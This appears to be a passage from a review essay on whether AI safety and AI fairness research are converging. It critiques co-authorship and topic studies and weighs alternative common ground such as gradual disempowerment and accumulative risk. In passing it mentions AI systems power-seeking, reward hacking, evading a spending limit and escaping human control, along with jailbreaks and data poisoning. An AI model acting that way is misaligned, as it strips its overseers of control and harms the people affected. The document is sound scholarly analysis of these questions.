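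The keywords also determined each paper's label. A paper that matched only "reward hacking" and "jailbreaking" would count as pure safety, and one that also matched "gender bias" would count as mixed. Only 609 papers, or 9.5%, were mixed. The rest divided almost evenly between pure safety and pure ethics.

Roytburg and Miller labeled authors in the same way, using all of each author's papers together. For the network analysis, they left out everyone with only one paper, and 51% of the remaining 4,564 authors were mixed. This suggests much more contact between the fields than the 9.5% figure does, but an author with twenty safety papers counts as mixed if one of them contains a single ethics keyword.

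Roytburg and Miller's best-known result is that 83.1% of collaborations were between researchers in the same field, a share known as homophily. If researchers had chosen their co-authors without regard to field, the figure would have been about 50%. Of the collaborations involving a safety researcher, 73.5% were with another safety researcher, and the equivalent figure for ethics was 68.2%.

Half the authors are mixed, yet 83.1% of collaborations stay within one group. Roytburg and Miller apparently assigned each mixed author to a side, since the three homophily figures fit together arithmetically if every author belongs to one side or the other. The 83.1% therefore includes collaborations by many people who have worked on both subjects. Roytburg and Miller do not explain how they assigned the mixed authors.

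Labelling authors by the papers they write also makes collaborators look alike. If an expert on discrimination and a robustness engineer write two papers together about jailbreaking, and these are their only papers in the sample, both count as safety researchers. Their collaboration across the two communities is then counted as evidence of separation. A purely safety author and a purely ethics author can never have written a paper together, because that paper would have made at least one of them mixed. Roytburg and Miller's statistical tests do not correct for this, since they compare the real network with versions in which the labels or the links are random. High homophily shows that people who write together tend to stick to one of the two subjects, but not that they came from the same community.

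Their network of papers avoids this problem by linking any two papers that share an author. Somebody who writes one paper on reward hacking and another on gender bias therefore creates a link between the two communities. Homophily in this network was 71.2%, compared with about 52% by chance. Of the links involving a safety paper, only 46.5% led to another safety paper, and the rest led to ethics papers.

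Roytburg and Miller attribute the lower figure to a small number of authors who work in both fields. Prolific authors do affect it greatly, because an author with 20 papers creates 190 links, while one with two papers creates only one. Still, 71.2% is probably the fairer summary of the divide, and it describes two fields that are clearly distinct but far from isolated from each other.

### How far apart are they?

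Roytburg and Miller also argue that the connection between the fields is fragile because it depends on a few people. If Ana and Carla have never written together but have both written with Ben, then Ben is on the shortest path between them. The best-connected 5% of authors, about 230 people, were on 88.1% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers.

When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random but kept the co-authorships the same, the top 5% still carried 86.4% of the paths, only 1.7 percentage points less than with the real labels. In most scientific networks, a few people have a great many co-authors, so most paths between any two groups will run through them. The difference is statistically significant but too small to support the claim that the two fields depend unusually heavily on a few brokers.

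They add that removing the best-connected authors damages the real network much faster than it damages the random networks, but their figures do not support this. After they removed 200 authors, the top group's share of paths had fallen 37 points in the real network and 39 points in the network with shuffled labels.

Their last measure is the number of steps between two researchers. Ana and Carla are two steps apart. The table shows how many pairs of authors a chain of each length can connect.

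| Maximum steps | Two safety researchers | Two ethics researchers | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

Five steps connect 16.9% of pairs of one ethics and one safety researcher, about a fifth less than the 21.5% expected if the labels were shuffled. This is good evidence of some separation. But Roytburg and Miller's appendix shows that an ethics researcher is less likely to be within five steps of a random colleague in ethics than of a random safety researcher. Part of the distance between the fields therefore comes from ethics researchers being far from one another.

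None of these figures shows a trend, because Roytburg and Miller pooled all six years. About two thirds of the papers date from 2023 or later, so the results mostly describe the period after the agency paper. Their data and code are public, so somebody could repeat the analysis for each year. It would be better still to label authors by what they published before 2023 and then look at their co-authors since then.

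The sample also represents the two communities imperfectly. FAccT and AIES supplied 1,349 papers, while the only specialised safety conference, which covers secure and trustworthy machine learning, supplied 112. Most of the safety papers came from general conferences and include ordinary engineering work on robustness. Roytburg and Miller excluded preprints, where much catastrophic-risk research appears, and counted "agentic AI" and "loss of control" as safety keywords. Their method could therefore show a move towards safety when a fairness researcher starts writing about agents, even if the researcher's colleagues and questions stay the same.

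### What the papers are about

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared what the two fields write about. The October 2026 revision of their study covers 1,775 papers from FAccT and AIES and 1,780 safety papers, all collected by July 2025.

One of their methods can show change over time. A program turns each title and abstract into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two lists **a** and **b** is the cosine of the angle between them:

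similarity = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but the calculation is the same with two. The lists (2, 1) and (1, 2) have a similarity of 4/5, or 0.8, and identical lists have a similarity of 1. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh paired every safety paper with every fairness paper from the same year and averaged the pairs' similarities.

The average rose over the years. Safety papers came closer to the typical fairness paper, but fairness papers did not move towards the typical safety paper in the same way. If this reflects a real change of interests, catastrophic-risk researchers have moved towards the interests of fairness researchers more than the reverse.

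The one-sided movement may not mean that the two communities have come closer. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools could have made scientific prose more uniform in recent years, but a common style would presumably bring both fields closer to each other's average, so it doesn't easily explain why the movement is one-sided. A change in subject matter might explain it. Safety researchers used to write a great deal about game-playing programs and simulated robots, and many now write about chatbots, which brings in words about people, language and offensive content. Their papers could come to resemble fairness papers even if they hadn't read any.

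The revised version moves this result to an appendix, where Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh explain that such figures helped them draw up their categories but were too coarse for much else. The result is weak evidence of a trend, but neither study contains any other direct evidence of one.

For their main comparison, one of the two authors read every title and abstract and assigned each paper up to three kinds of risk by hand. They highlight seven risks that both fields study.

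| Shared risk | What fairness research tends to ask | What safety research tends to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Unexplained decisions | Can the person affected understand and act on the explanation? | What is happening inside the model, and can we monitor or control it? |
| Wrongly specified systems | Where do people and AI misunderstand each other, and what biases appear in use? | Did the designers misjudge what the system needs to do or can do? |
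| Poor benchmarks | Do the tests measure fair outcomes? | Do the tests reveal weak performance, misuse or uncontrollable abilities? |
| Weak governance | Who is liable? | Is the system reliable throughout its life? |
| Opaque data | Where did the data come from, and did anyone have the right to use them? | How do the data affect what the model can do and what it memorises? |
| Changing conditions | Does a fair system stay fair when the data change? | Does a working system keep working? |
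| Malicious use | Can people misuse AI to impersonate others or give robots immoral orders? | Can attackers get round a model's safeguards or poison its training data? |

This overlap is substantial on some topics. In the revised study, 152 fairness papers dealt with missing or unhelpful explanations, and 132 safety papers dealt with a lack of interpretability. On other topics there is little overlap. Jailbreaking was a topic of 82 safety papers, but only seven fairness papers dealt with jailbreaking or cyberattacks.

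Agency is not among the seven kinds of risk that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh identified. This counts against agency having become common ground by mid-2025, though less than it might seem. In Chan and colleagues' framework, agency is a property of systems that can contribute to many kinds of risk, so a paper on agents could appear under several headings. The collection also ended before much of the research on commercial agents came out, including the second edition of the AI Agent Index.

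Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh report that fairness researchers usually study what happens when people interact with an agent, while safety researchers concentrate on what agents do by themselves or to one another. With a travel-booking agent, for instance, a fairness researcher might check whether it finds worse deals for customers who write in broken English, and a safety researcher might check whether it gets around its spending limit. Both could use the same definition of an agent and still have no use for each other's results.

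The two fields are closest in their work on how to give a system the right goals. Both have studied how to find out what people value and how to make AI systems, including agents, act accordingly. Their methods still differ. Fairness researchers often involve the people affected, which safety researchers almost never do. Safety researchers monitor the reasoning that models write out, a method that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not find in fairness research.

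### Four ways of dealing with the divide

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish four ways researchers can deal with the tension between the fields. To count the papers that take each approach, they had a language model score the full text of each paper from 1 to 4 on two scales. The first, engagement, measures how directly the paper addresses the other field's positions or the tension between the fields. The second, integration, measures how far it brings the concerns or methods of both fields into one framework.

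| Mode | What researchers do | Engagement | Integration | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation | Try to discredit the other side | High | Low | 32 |
| Disengagement | Avoid the other side's arguments altogether | Low | Low | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Work alongside the other side, or borrow from it, without discussing their differences | Low | High | 72 |
| Critical bridging | Set out the disagreements and look for work to do together | High | High | 59 |

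Each mode has benefits and drawbacks. Confrontation can expose whose evidence counts and who gets funding, but it may turn into personal attacks. Disengagement lets people get on with technical work but leaves stereotypes about the other side unchallenged. Coexistence can hold a broad coalition together in front of regulators, but each field may rediscover what the other already knows. Critical bridging addresses disagreements openly, but some cannot be resolved, and compromise can weaken demands that should stay strong.

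Disengagement fits the published record best, accounting for 95.4% of the papers. But Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define it as a deliberate refusal to engage, and the scores cannot show whether any of it was deliberate. "Inattention" would be a better word for most of it, since someone writing about a new fairness metric has no particular reason to discuss loss of control. Most papers in any field don't discuss the neighbouring one, and without a comparison from elsewhere in science we cannot tell whether 95.4% is unusual.

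Confrontation is rarer than the public quarrel of 2023 suggests. It is more common in fairness papers, which fits Häggström's impression that the calls for silence came mostly from that side. One fairness paper calls worries about loss of control "an extremely premature set of concerns". Safety papers also contain dismissals, such as the claim that "we do not need machines that are Full Ethical Agents". Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh observe that much of this dispute is about how capable AI can become, not about moral values. Their sample excludes social media and web forums, where people are often ruder than in conference papers.

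The line between coexistence and bridging is harder to defend. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's example of coexistence is a 2024 FAccT paper by Saffron Huang and colleagues, who held a public deliberation about how a language model should behave and used the results to align it. The paper applies a participatory method, long favoured by fairness researchers, to a central problem of safety research. It scores low on engagement only because it doesn't discuss safety researchers' main concerns. People who care about shared problems might count it as a success.

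Chan and colleagues' 2023 paper presents the same difficulty. It appeared at FAccT, so it belongs to the population that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh studied. It discusses reward hacking and power-seeking, but never names catastrophic-risk research as a field or mentions the quarrel. Under the scoring instructions, using the other field's topics "is NOT engagement by itself", so the paper would probably count as coexistence at best, even though its argument connects the two fields' concerns. The count of 59 bridging papers therefore measures open discussion of the divide better than it measures shared work. Adding the 72 coexistence papers brings the total to 131, which is still under 4% of the sample.

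The bridging papers do not focus on agency either. A language model also identified the main topics of all the papers outside the disengaged majority. Among the bridging papers, 59% dealt with technical safety measures and 49% with safety testing. Human oversight was a topic in 20%, about twice the share in the coexistence papers, and power-seeking by AI in only 7%, or about four papers.

### A joint conference and a few co-authors

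The clearest institutional sign of convergence is the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), whose name includes both fields. Roytburg and Miller presented their study at its second conference, in 2026, and call it "an inaugural act of unification". Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite the association's launch as evidence that efforts to bridge the two fields are already under way.

However, Roytburg and Miller point out that IASEAI's call for papers still tended to put safety and ethics in separate tracks. They would like joint tracks, reviewers from both fields, and workshops and doctoral events that require technical researchers and social scientists to write together. These changes would make it harder for the two communities to share a conference but keep their work separate. Neither study examined whether people who present there go on to collaborate, which would be a fairer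 test of whether the communities have come closer than the conference programme is.

Some collaborations cross the divide. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) has many authors, including Alan Chan and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who has published on both structural injustice and existential risk. A 2025 research agenda for "sociotechnical" AI safety brings social science into safety research. David Krueger, who helped lead the 2023 agency paper, wrote the agenda with Luke Thorburn, who co-wrote *Views on AI aren't binary*, and a dozen others.

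These people were already interested in both subjects, so their collaborations are little evidence about everyone else. But Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh deliberately left sociotechnical safety out of their analysis as a separate category, because they found it unclear what the term meant in practice. Sociotechnical safety is one of the first places to look for convergence, so their figures may understate how much there has been.

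### Could the 2023 paper have made a difference?

Even a clear trend would not show that Chan and colleagues caused it. ChatGPT came out a few months before their paper, and companies soon began selling agents. Both communities would have had good reasons to study agents even if nobody had written about the four characteristics. Public arguments, new funding and new laws also affected researchers in those years.

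Attempts to bring the two communities together also predate the agency framing. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite Prunkl and Whittlestone, who argued at AIES in 2020 that the split between near-term and long-term research was causing confusion and conflict. A year later, Stix and Maas proposed that the two sides cooperate on selected policies while keeping their separate views. The 2023 paper could as easily be a result of this movement as a cause of it.

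Neither study was designed to trace the influence of a single work, and neither cites the 2023 paper, although Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite its sequel, *Visibility into AI Agents*. Roytburg and Miller chose co-authorship over citations because citations are a noisy sign of influence, while co-authors have to engage fully with each other's research. Co-authorship is a sensible measure of whether people work together, but it can miss ideas that spread between people who never meet.

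A citation study would give a better answer, but nobody appears to have published one. It could start by collecting every work that cites the 2023 paper and classifying each work's authors by their earlier publications, not by the work's keywords. This would show whether researchers from both communities cite the paper, or mainly people who already belonged to both.

The next step would be to read each citation in context and sort the citations by whether they support the definition of agency, a particular harm, or the connection between present harms and loss of control. Simply counting them would treat even OpenAI's apparently mistaken citation about self-driving cars as evidence of influence. If few works cited the paper for the connection, that would confirm what the scattered citations from catastrophic-risk researchers suggest, that the paper's vocabulary has spread further than its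 argument.

To look for an effect on behaviour, the study would need a comparison group of similar researchers who did not cite the paper:

estimated effect = change among those who cited it − change among those who did not

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5% of the citing researchers' references were to the other field before 2023 and 9% were afterwards. If the comparison group's share rose from 5% to 8%, the estimated effect would be the difference between the two increases, which is one percentage point. Subtracting the comparison group's increase removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as the arrival of ChatGPT.

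A citation study would still be open to selection bias, because researchers choose what to cite. Someone about to take an interest in the other field would be more likely to read a paper that connects the two, and would have changed direction anyway. It would help to check whether researchers who cite the paper and those who don't were already diverging before June 2023, and to ask researchers how they came to the subject. With these checks, the study could find good evidence of influence, but it could not establish what would have happened without the paper.

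## Would something other than agency make better common ground?

Several rival proposals cover more of the harms both communities care about than agency does, but none is better in every respect. Good common ground should cover the harms that matter to each side, give researchers something to work on together, and leave their disagreements visible. An agreement that hides disagreements is likely to fail as soon as a decision depends on them.

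Agency has a mixed record on these tests. It applies to systems that might resist their operators, but not to many cases of bias or misuse. It has led to shared work, such as the AI Agent Index. But the 2023 paper never mentioned extinction, so it didn't address one of the deepest disagreements.

### Dropping "near-term" and "long-term"

The oldest proposals predate the agency paper and try to remove the division between near-term and long-term research. *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018) proposes instead distinguishing people who develop AI out of intellectual interest from people who want it to benefit society. This would put most fairness and catastrophic-risk researchers on the same side.

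Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, argued that each side has reasons to use the other's work. Policies and collaborations that begin now could affect how more advanced AI turns out, and people who study present problems could use the other side's forecasts and contingency planning.

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, went further and took the two labels apart. They found that the labels mix four separate choices about what to study:

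- capabilities: today's AI systems or much more advanced ones;
- impacts: immediate effects on society or effects far into the future;
- certainty: well-understood problems or speculative ones;
- extremity: harms of every size or mainly the very large ones.

Each is a matter of degree. Research on whether today's algorithms could make inequality permanent concerns both current capabilities and long-term impacts, a combination that the usual labels don't cover. Prunkl and Whittlestone suspect that researchers have neglected such questions partly for that reason.

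Prunkl and Whittlestone's best evidence is a dispute from 2016. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued against Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI by citing a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument didn't depend on superhuman AI arriving soon. According to Prunkl and Whittlestone, the two sides really disagreed about whether work on the danger was important and feasible today, and they could have discussed that directly.

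This approach does very well on the third test, because it asks people to state their assumptions. It does less to produce shared work. Prunkl and Whittlestone think much of the divide may come from a tension between studying well-understood problems and studying potentially extreme ones. A researcher can understand why a colleague chose the other kind of problem and still have no reason to work on it with them.

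### Agreeing on a rule without agreeing on the reasons

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, suggest leaving the deep disagreements unresolved. They borrow from constitutional law the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same measure for different reasons without trying to settle which reasons are right. Such an agreement suits cases where the underlying disagreement looks intractable and the practical problem is urgent. They cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as an achievement that such agreements made possible.

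They name four promising areas: norms for publishing research that others could misuse, military AI, disinformation, and citizens' independence from systems that secretly shape what they see and think. For example, a hypothetical rule in the last area would require any company or government that uses AI to personalise political content to publish who controls the system and what it is trained to maximise, and to let outside auditors test whether it changes users' opinions.

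Fairness and catastrophic-risk researchers could both support the rule without agreeing on how likely superintelligence is. A fairness researcher could support it because it identifies who is accountable and because auditors could check whether the system manipulates some groups more than others. A catastrophic-risk researcher could support it out of fear of value lock-in, Stix and Maas's term for one generation using technology to impose its values on all later ones. The audit would also test for the incentive to make users more predictable, which Krueger and colleagues described.

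If auditors found a system that was extremely good at changing people's minds, fairness researchers might want to publish the full results so that the people affected could sue. Catastrophic-risk researchers might want to keep the method secret so that nobody could copy it. The rule doesn't settle this disagreement, because its supporters never discussed what it was for. Stix and Maas acknowledge that such agreements can be brittle in this way.

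They also warn that a quick agreement on one policy could end a discussion that would have led both sides to a better one. Vague agreements are worse, because a statement like "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development" hides the disagreement without producing a policy, whereas a certification scheme with specified safety tests commits people to something.

Stix and Maas support their case for cooperation with three historical examples. Nanotechnology researchers quarrelled in public in the early 2000s and, according to Stix and Maas, missed a chance to promote responsible development. Biologists met at Asilomar in 1975 and set shared standards for research on recombinant DNA. Scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missiles helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting them. Three selected cases can't show that unity produces influence. The missile scientists also already agreed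 on what they opposed, so their success supports organising allies more than it supports making peace with critics.

Still, the overlap between the remedies that people proposed after the Hugging Face break-in suggests that agreement of this kind is realistic.

### Concentrated power as the shared cause

Another proposal is to trace both kinds of harm to the power of a few AI companies, which decide what to build and whom to put at risk with little outside control. If AI is overhyped, these companies can use promises about the future to excuse the harm their products do now. If it is close to superintelligence, they are risking everybody's lives. Competition law, liability and limits on computing power could restrain them in either case, so people could act together without first agreeing on how capable AI will become.

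Such a coalition has some basis. Bristow and colleagues report that both communities think technology companies usually fail to take ethics and responsibility seriously, and that both support many of the same policies. A focus on power also covers harms that a focus on agency misses, such as the use of people's photographs without consent.

But power explains who took a risk better than it explains what went wrong. A small charity can use a biased hiring program, and a public laboratory under perfect democratic oversight could still lose control of a system it didn't understand.

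The two communities may also disagree about whether to spread power or centralise it, even if they agree that power is the problem. Breaking up the largest laboratories or releasing their models openly would spread power, but it would also give more people access to dangerous models. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, writes that the danger of a sudden AI takeover calls for centralised control, similar to nuclear non-proliferation. Someone who mainly fears unaccountable institutions may object that this would create another one.

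### Accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh writes mainly about a slower danger than the familiar scenario in which a superintelligent system causes a sudden catastrophe. She calls that scenario the decisive hypothesis. In her alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society until some further event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh later suggested this work as a starting point for a single continuum.

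Suppose, for example, that a society can survive any shock smaller than 10. Four AI-related disruptions each reduce that limit by 2, to a final limit of 2. A shock of 3 now destroys the society, though it would have survived that shock easily before the disruptions. No single disruption was a catastrophe, and the final shock wasn't unusually large.

In a scenario Kasirzadeh imagines happening by 2040, AI has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, deepfakes have made public debate almost impossible, and governments watch their citizens constantly. An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, disinformation hampers the response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

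No system in this story needs to escape human control, so the hypothesis covers misuse and dependence as well as misbehaving agents. It also suggests work the two fields could share. Kasirzadeh wants separate bodies to monitor different sectors and exchange data, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. Researchers have begun to use the idea. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models gradual loss of control as an unintentional process involving many agents, with no single defining event. Rating the agency of any one system would miss such a process.

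One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh answers that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. Interconnection makes a global collapse more plausible, but it doesn't show that the collapse would be permanent. The case for accumulative *catastrophic* risk, a weaker claim she also allows, is therefore stronger than the case for accumulative existential risk.

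Fairness researchers have a different reason to hesitate. The hypothesis brings present harms into the study of existential risk because they might help destroy civilisation. But a program that unfairly rejects a woman's job application has wronged her even if civilisation is in no danger. Kasirzadeh recognises that not all social risks have existential implications, and her scenario focuses on those that could affect whole systems. Someone who adopted the hypothesis as the only common ground would still have to explain why the other harms matter.

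### Gradual disempowerment

In another slow scenario, people lose influence because nobody needs them any more. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea in detail. David Krueger is one of its six authors, and its argument expands the 2023 agency paper's concern about collective self-government.

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because these systems depend on people. People exert some influence deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy. They have more influence simply because companies need workers and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. For over a century, about 60% of America's economic output has paid for labour. If AI did the work, most of that money, and the influence that comes with it, would go elsewhere by default.

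Competition would make this hard to resist, because companies that kept people in charge might lose to those that did not. The political danger is already visible in governments that live on oil revenue, which depend less on taxing their citizens and so have less reason to listen to them. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies might behave the same way. If it used the money to support people who had lost their jobs, they would rely on a government that no longer needed their taxes.

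People might remain rich in this scenario but have little influence, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet even basic needs. Neither requires an AI that schemes to gain power.

The idea has already led to research on AI in everyday use. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies disempowerment in real conversations with language models and connects it to the argument of Kulveit and colleagues. It predicts that people will compete against teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete against fully autonomous systems. If those teams win because they are efficient, but their work reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from what people want. Both communities could study how people use assistants now without agreeing on where that use will lead.

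*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that the convincing versions of the scenario either rely on misaligned AI or end with a few humans in power, so the scenario is a useful way to look at two known risks rather than a separate risk. The first half of this objection depends on what "misaligned" means. If an AI is aligned when it does what its developer wants, competition between companies with perfectly aligned systems could still leave most people without influence. The second half is harder to answer, and Kulveit and colleagues say only that power might pass to AI systems instead. This may not matter much for finding common ground, since a small ruling group would worry fairness researchers at least as much as AI systems in power would.

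They are more likely to object to the claim that society is "fairly aligned" with human preferences today, and to ask whose preferences those are. Kulveit and colleagues say explicitly that they are not claiming present institutions are just. But describing "humanity" as losing its influence treats people as one group, even though some of them never had much influence.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises both slow scenarios as technologically deterministic. He reads them as accounts in which developments only reinforce the danger and society slides into catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He prefers the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that technology opens a door and people decide whether to go through it.

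The criticism is somewhat unfair. Kasirzadeh describes citizens resisting surveillance, and Kulveit and colleagues discuss at length why people might fail to coordinate. But both describe resistance failing and say little about when it would succeed. Successful resistance could change the outcome. In the numerical example, if the society recovered 1 point after each disruption, its limit would fall only to 6, and it would survive the shock of 3. How quickly institutions recover is a question for historians and sociologists, whose methods fairness researchers already use.

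### Sociotechnical safety

Sociotechnical safety means studying an AI system together with the people, institutions and incentives around it. In *AI safety on whose terms?*, Lazar and Nelson (2023) argue that only this approach can limit both the current and the potential dangers of advanced AI. At the time, companies were reportedly investing heavily in technical safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from existing products.

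A purely technical test of a program that decides which hospital patients need urgent care would measure how often it is right. A sociotechnical study would also cover whether nurses have time to check its decisions and whether managers penalise those who overrule it. Even if the program passed the technical test, its mistakes could still kill patients if nobody felt able to correct them. OpenAI's handling of the early warnings before the Hugging Face break-in supports the same point.

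People close to both communities support this approach. Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024) reports that an event in November 2023 brought AI safety and fairness researchers together to talk. Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* notes that safety engineering has long used such methods. Krueger and Thorburn's *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* finds that the different camps want many of the same outcomes.

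The term's scope is less clear, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh point out that its difference from existing safety research is unclear too. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* applies the term to the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which recommends independent audits and covers discrimination. A laboratory that asks the public how its chatbot should behave could use the same term for very different work. If the term means only that safety depends on people as well as machines, hardly anyone would disagree, and it would not help a funder choose between two projects.

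An even broader definition has the same problem. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) discusses the view that any research meant to prevent or reduce harm from AI counts as AI safety. That definition would put the two communities in one field, but they would disagree about its priorities as much as before.

### How the proposals compare

| Common ground | Harms it covers | Shared work | Are disagreements visible? |
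|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Harms that delegation causes or amplifies | Measuring, documenting and limiting agents | Partly; the 2023 paper leaves out extinction |
| Four dimensions in place of two labels | All, but only as topics to classify | Little beyond clearer debate | Yes |
| Agreement on rules | Whatever a given rule addresses | Drafting and defending policy | No, by design |
| Concentrated power | Most harms involving large companies | Campaigns, lawsuits and regulation | Partly; it hides disputes over who should hold power |
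| Accumulative risk | Harms that weaken whole societies | Monitoring and simulation | Partly; it can hide why small harms matter in themselves |
| Gradual disempowerment | Loss of economic, political and cultural influence | Studying dependence on AI | Partly; it treats humanity as one group |
| Sociotechnical safety | Potentially all | Studying systems in use | Rarely, while the term stays vague |

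*The ratings are the author's own judgements.*

Gradual disempowerment is probably the best alternative for research. It includes a form of loss of control that fairness researchers can take seriously without believing in superintelligence, and parts of it can be measured now. For policy, agreeing on specific rules requires less of people. Agency remains more useful for assessing a particular product, because an evaluator can check whether the product plans ahead or acts without approval, but not how it affects the resilience of civilisation.

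The proposals are also compatible. Researchers could use the four dimensions to state what they disagree about, study disempowerment together, and support a rule on political content for different reasons.

### When bridging does harm

Some people think the search for common ground is a mistake. Tech Policy Press' *The Siren Song of AI Safety* draws on scholarship about American prisons to warn that appeals to "safety" have turned demands for structural change into administrative projects. For example, campaigners who want the police to stop using face recognition might be invited to help write a testing standard for it. If they accept, the discussion moves from whether the police should have the technology to how accurate it must be.

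The imbalance between the communities makes this worse. The same article describes AI safety as well-funded, well-connected and increasingly able to set the terms of debate. In a joint project, fairness researchers would be the weaker partner and might contribute mostly credibility.

Others object to any cooperation with catastrophic-risk research. Bristow and colleagues report that some fairness researchers trace the concerns of catastrophic-risk research to eugenics. Anyone who believes this will think cooperation lends respectability to a harmful ideology. Bristow and colleagues answer with the philosopher John Rawls's distinction between a concept, such as justice, and a particular conception of it. An objectionable conception of AI safety need not discredit the general aim of making AI safe.

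They believe opponents of bridging the two fields are a minority, but they offer no survey and withhold the relevant references to protect individuals. They add that many people would support a shared vision in return for reasonable concessions. For instance, some fairness researchers want the other side to acknowledge that talk of existential risk benefits technology companies, whether or not the risk is real.

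Even Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who favour bridging, admit that they may underestimate the value of confrontation where compromise would weaken regulation or give companies an easy way to look responsible. They want a method for deciding where bridging should end and political negotiation should begin, but do not offer one.

One could reasonably start by asking whether the two sides want incompatible things. A city cannot both ban police face recognition and certify it for police use, so the supporters of each policy should argue in public and let elected representatives decide. If both sides want the same law on reporting AI incidents, they can support it now and argue about their reasons later.

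Disagreements about facts need evidence more than compromise. Bristow and colleagues recommend adversarial collaborations, in which opponents work together to identify testable assumptions they disagree on. The likelihood of losing control of AI would be a good subject for one, since so many other disagreements depend on it.
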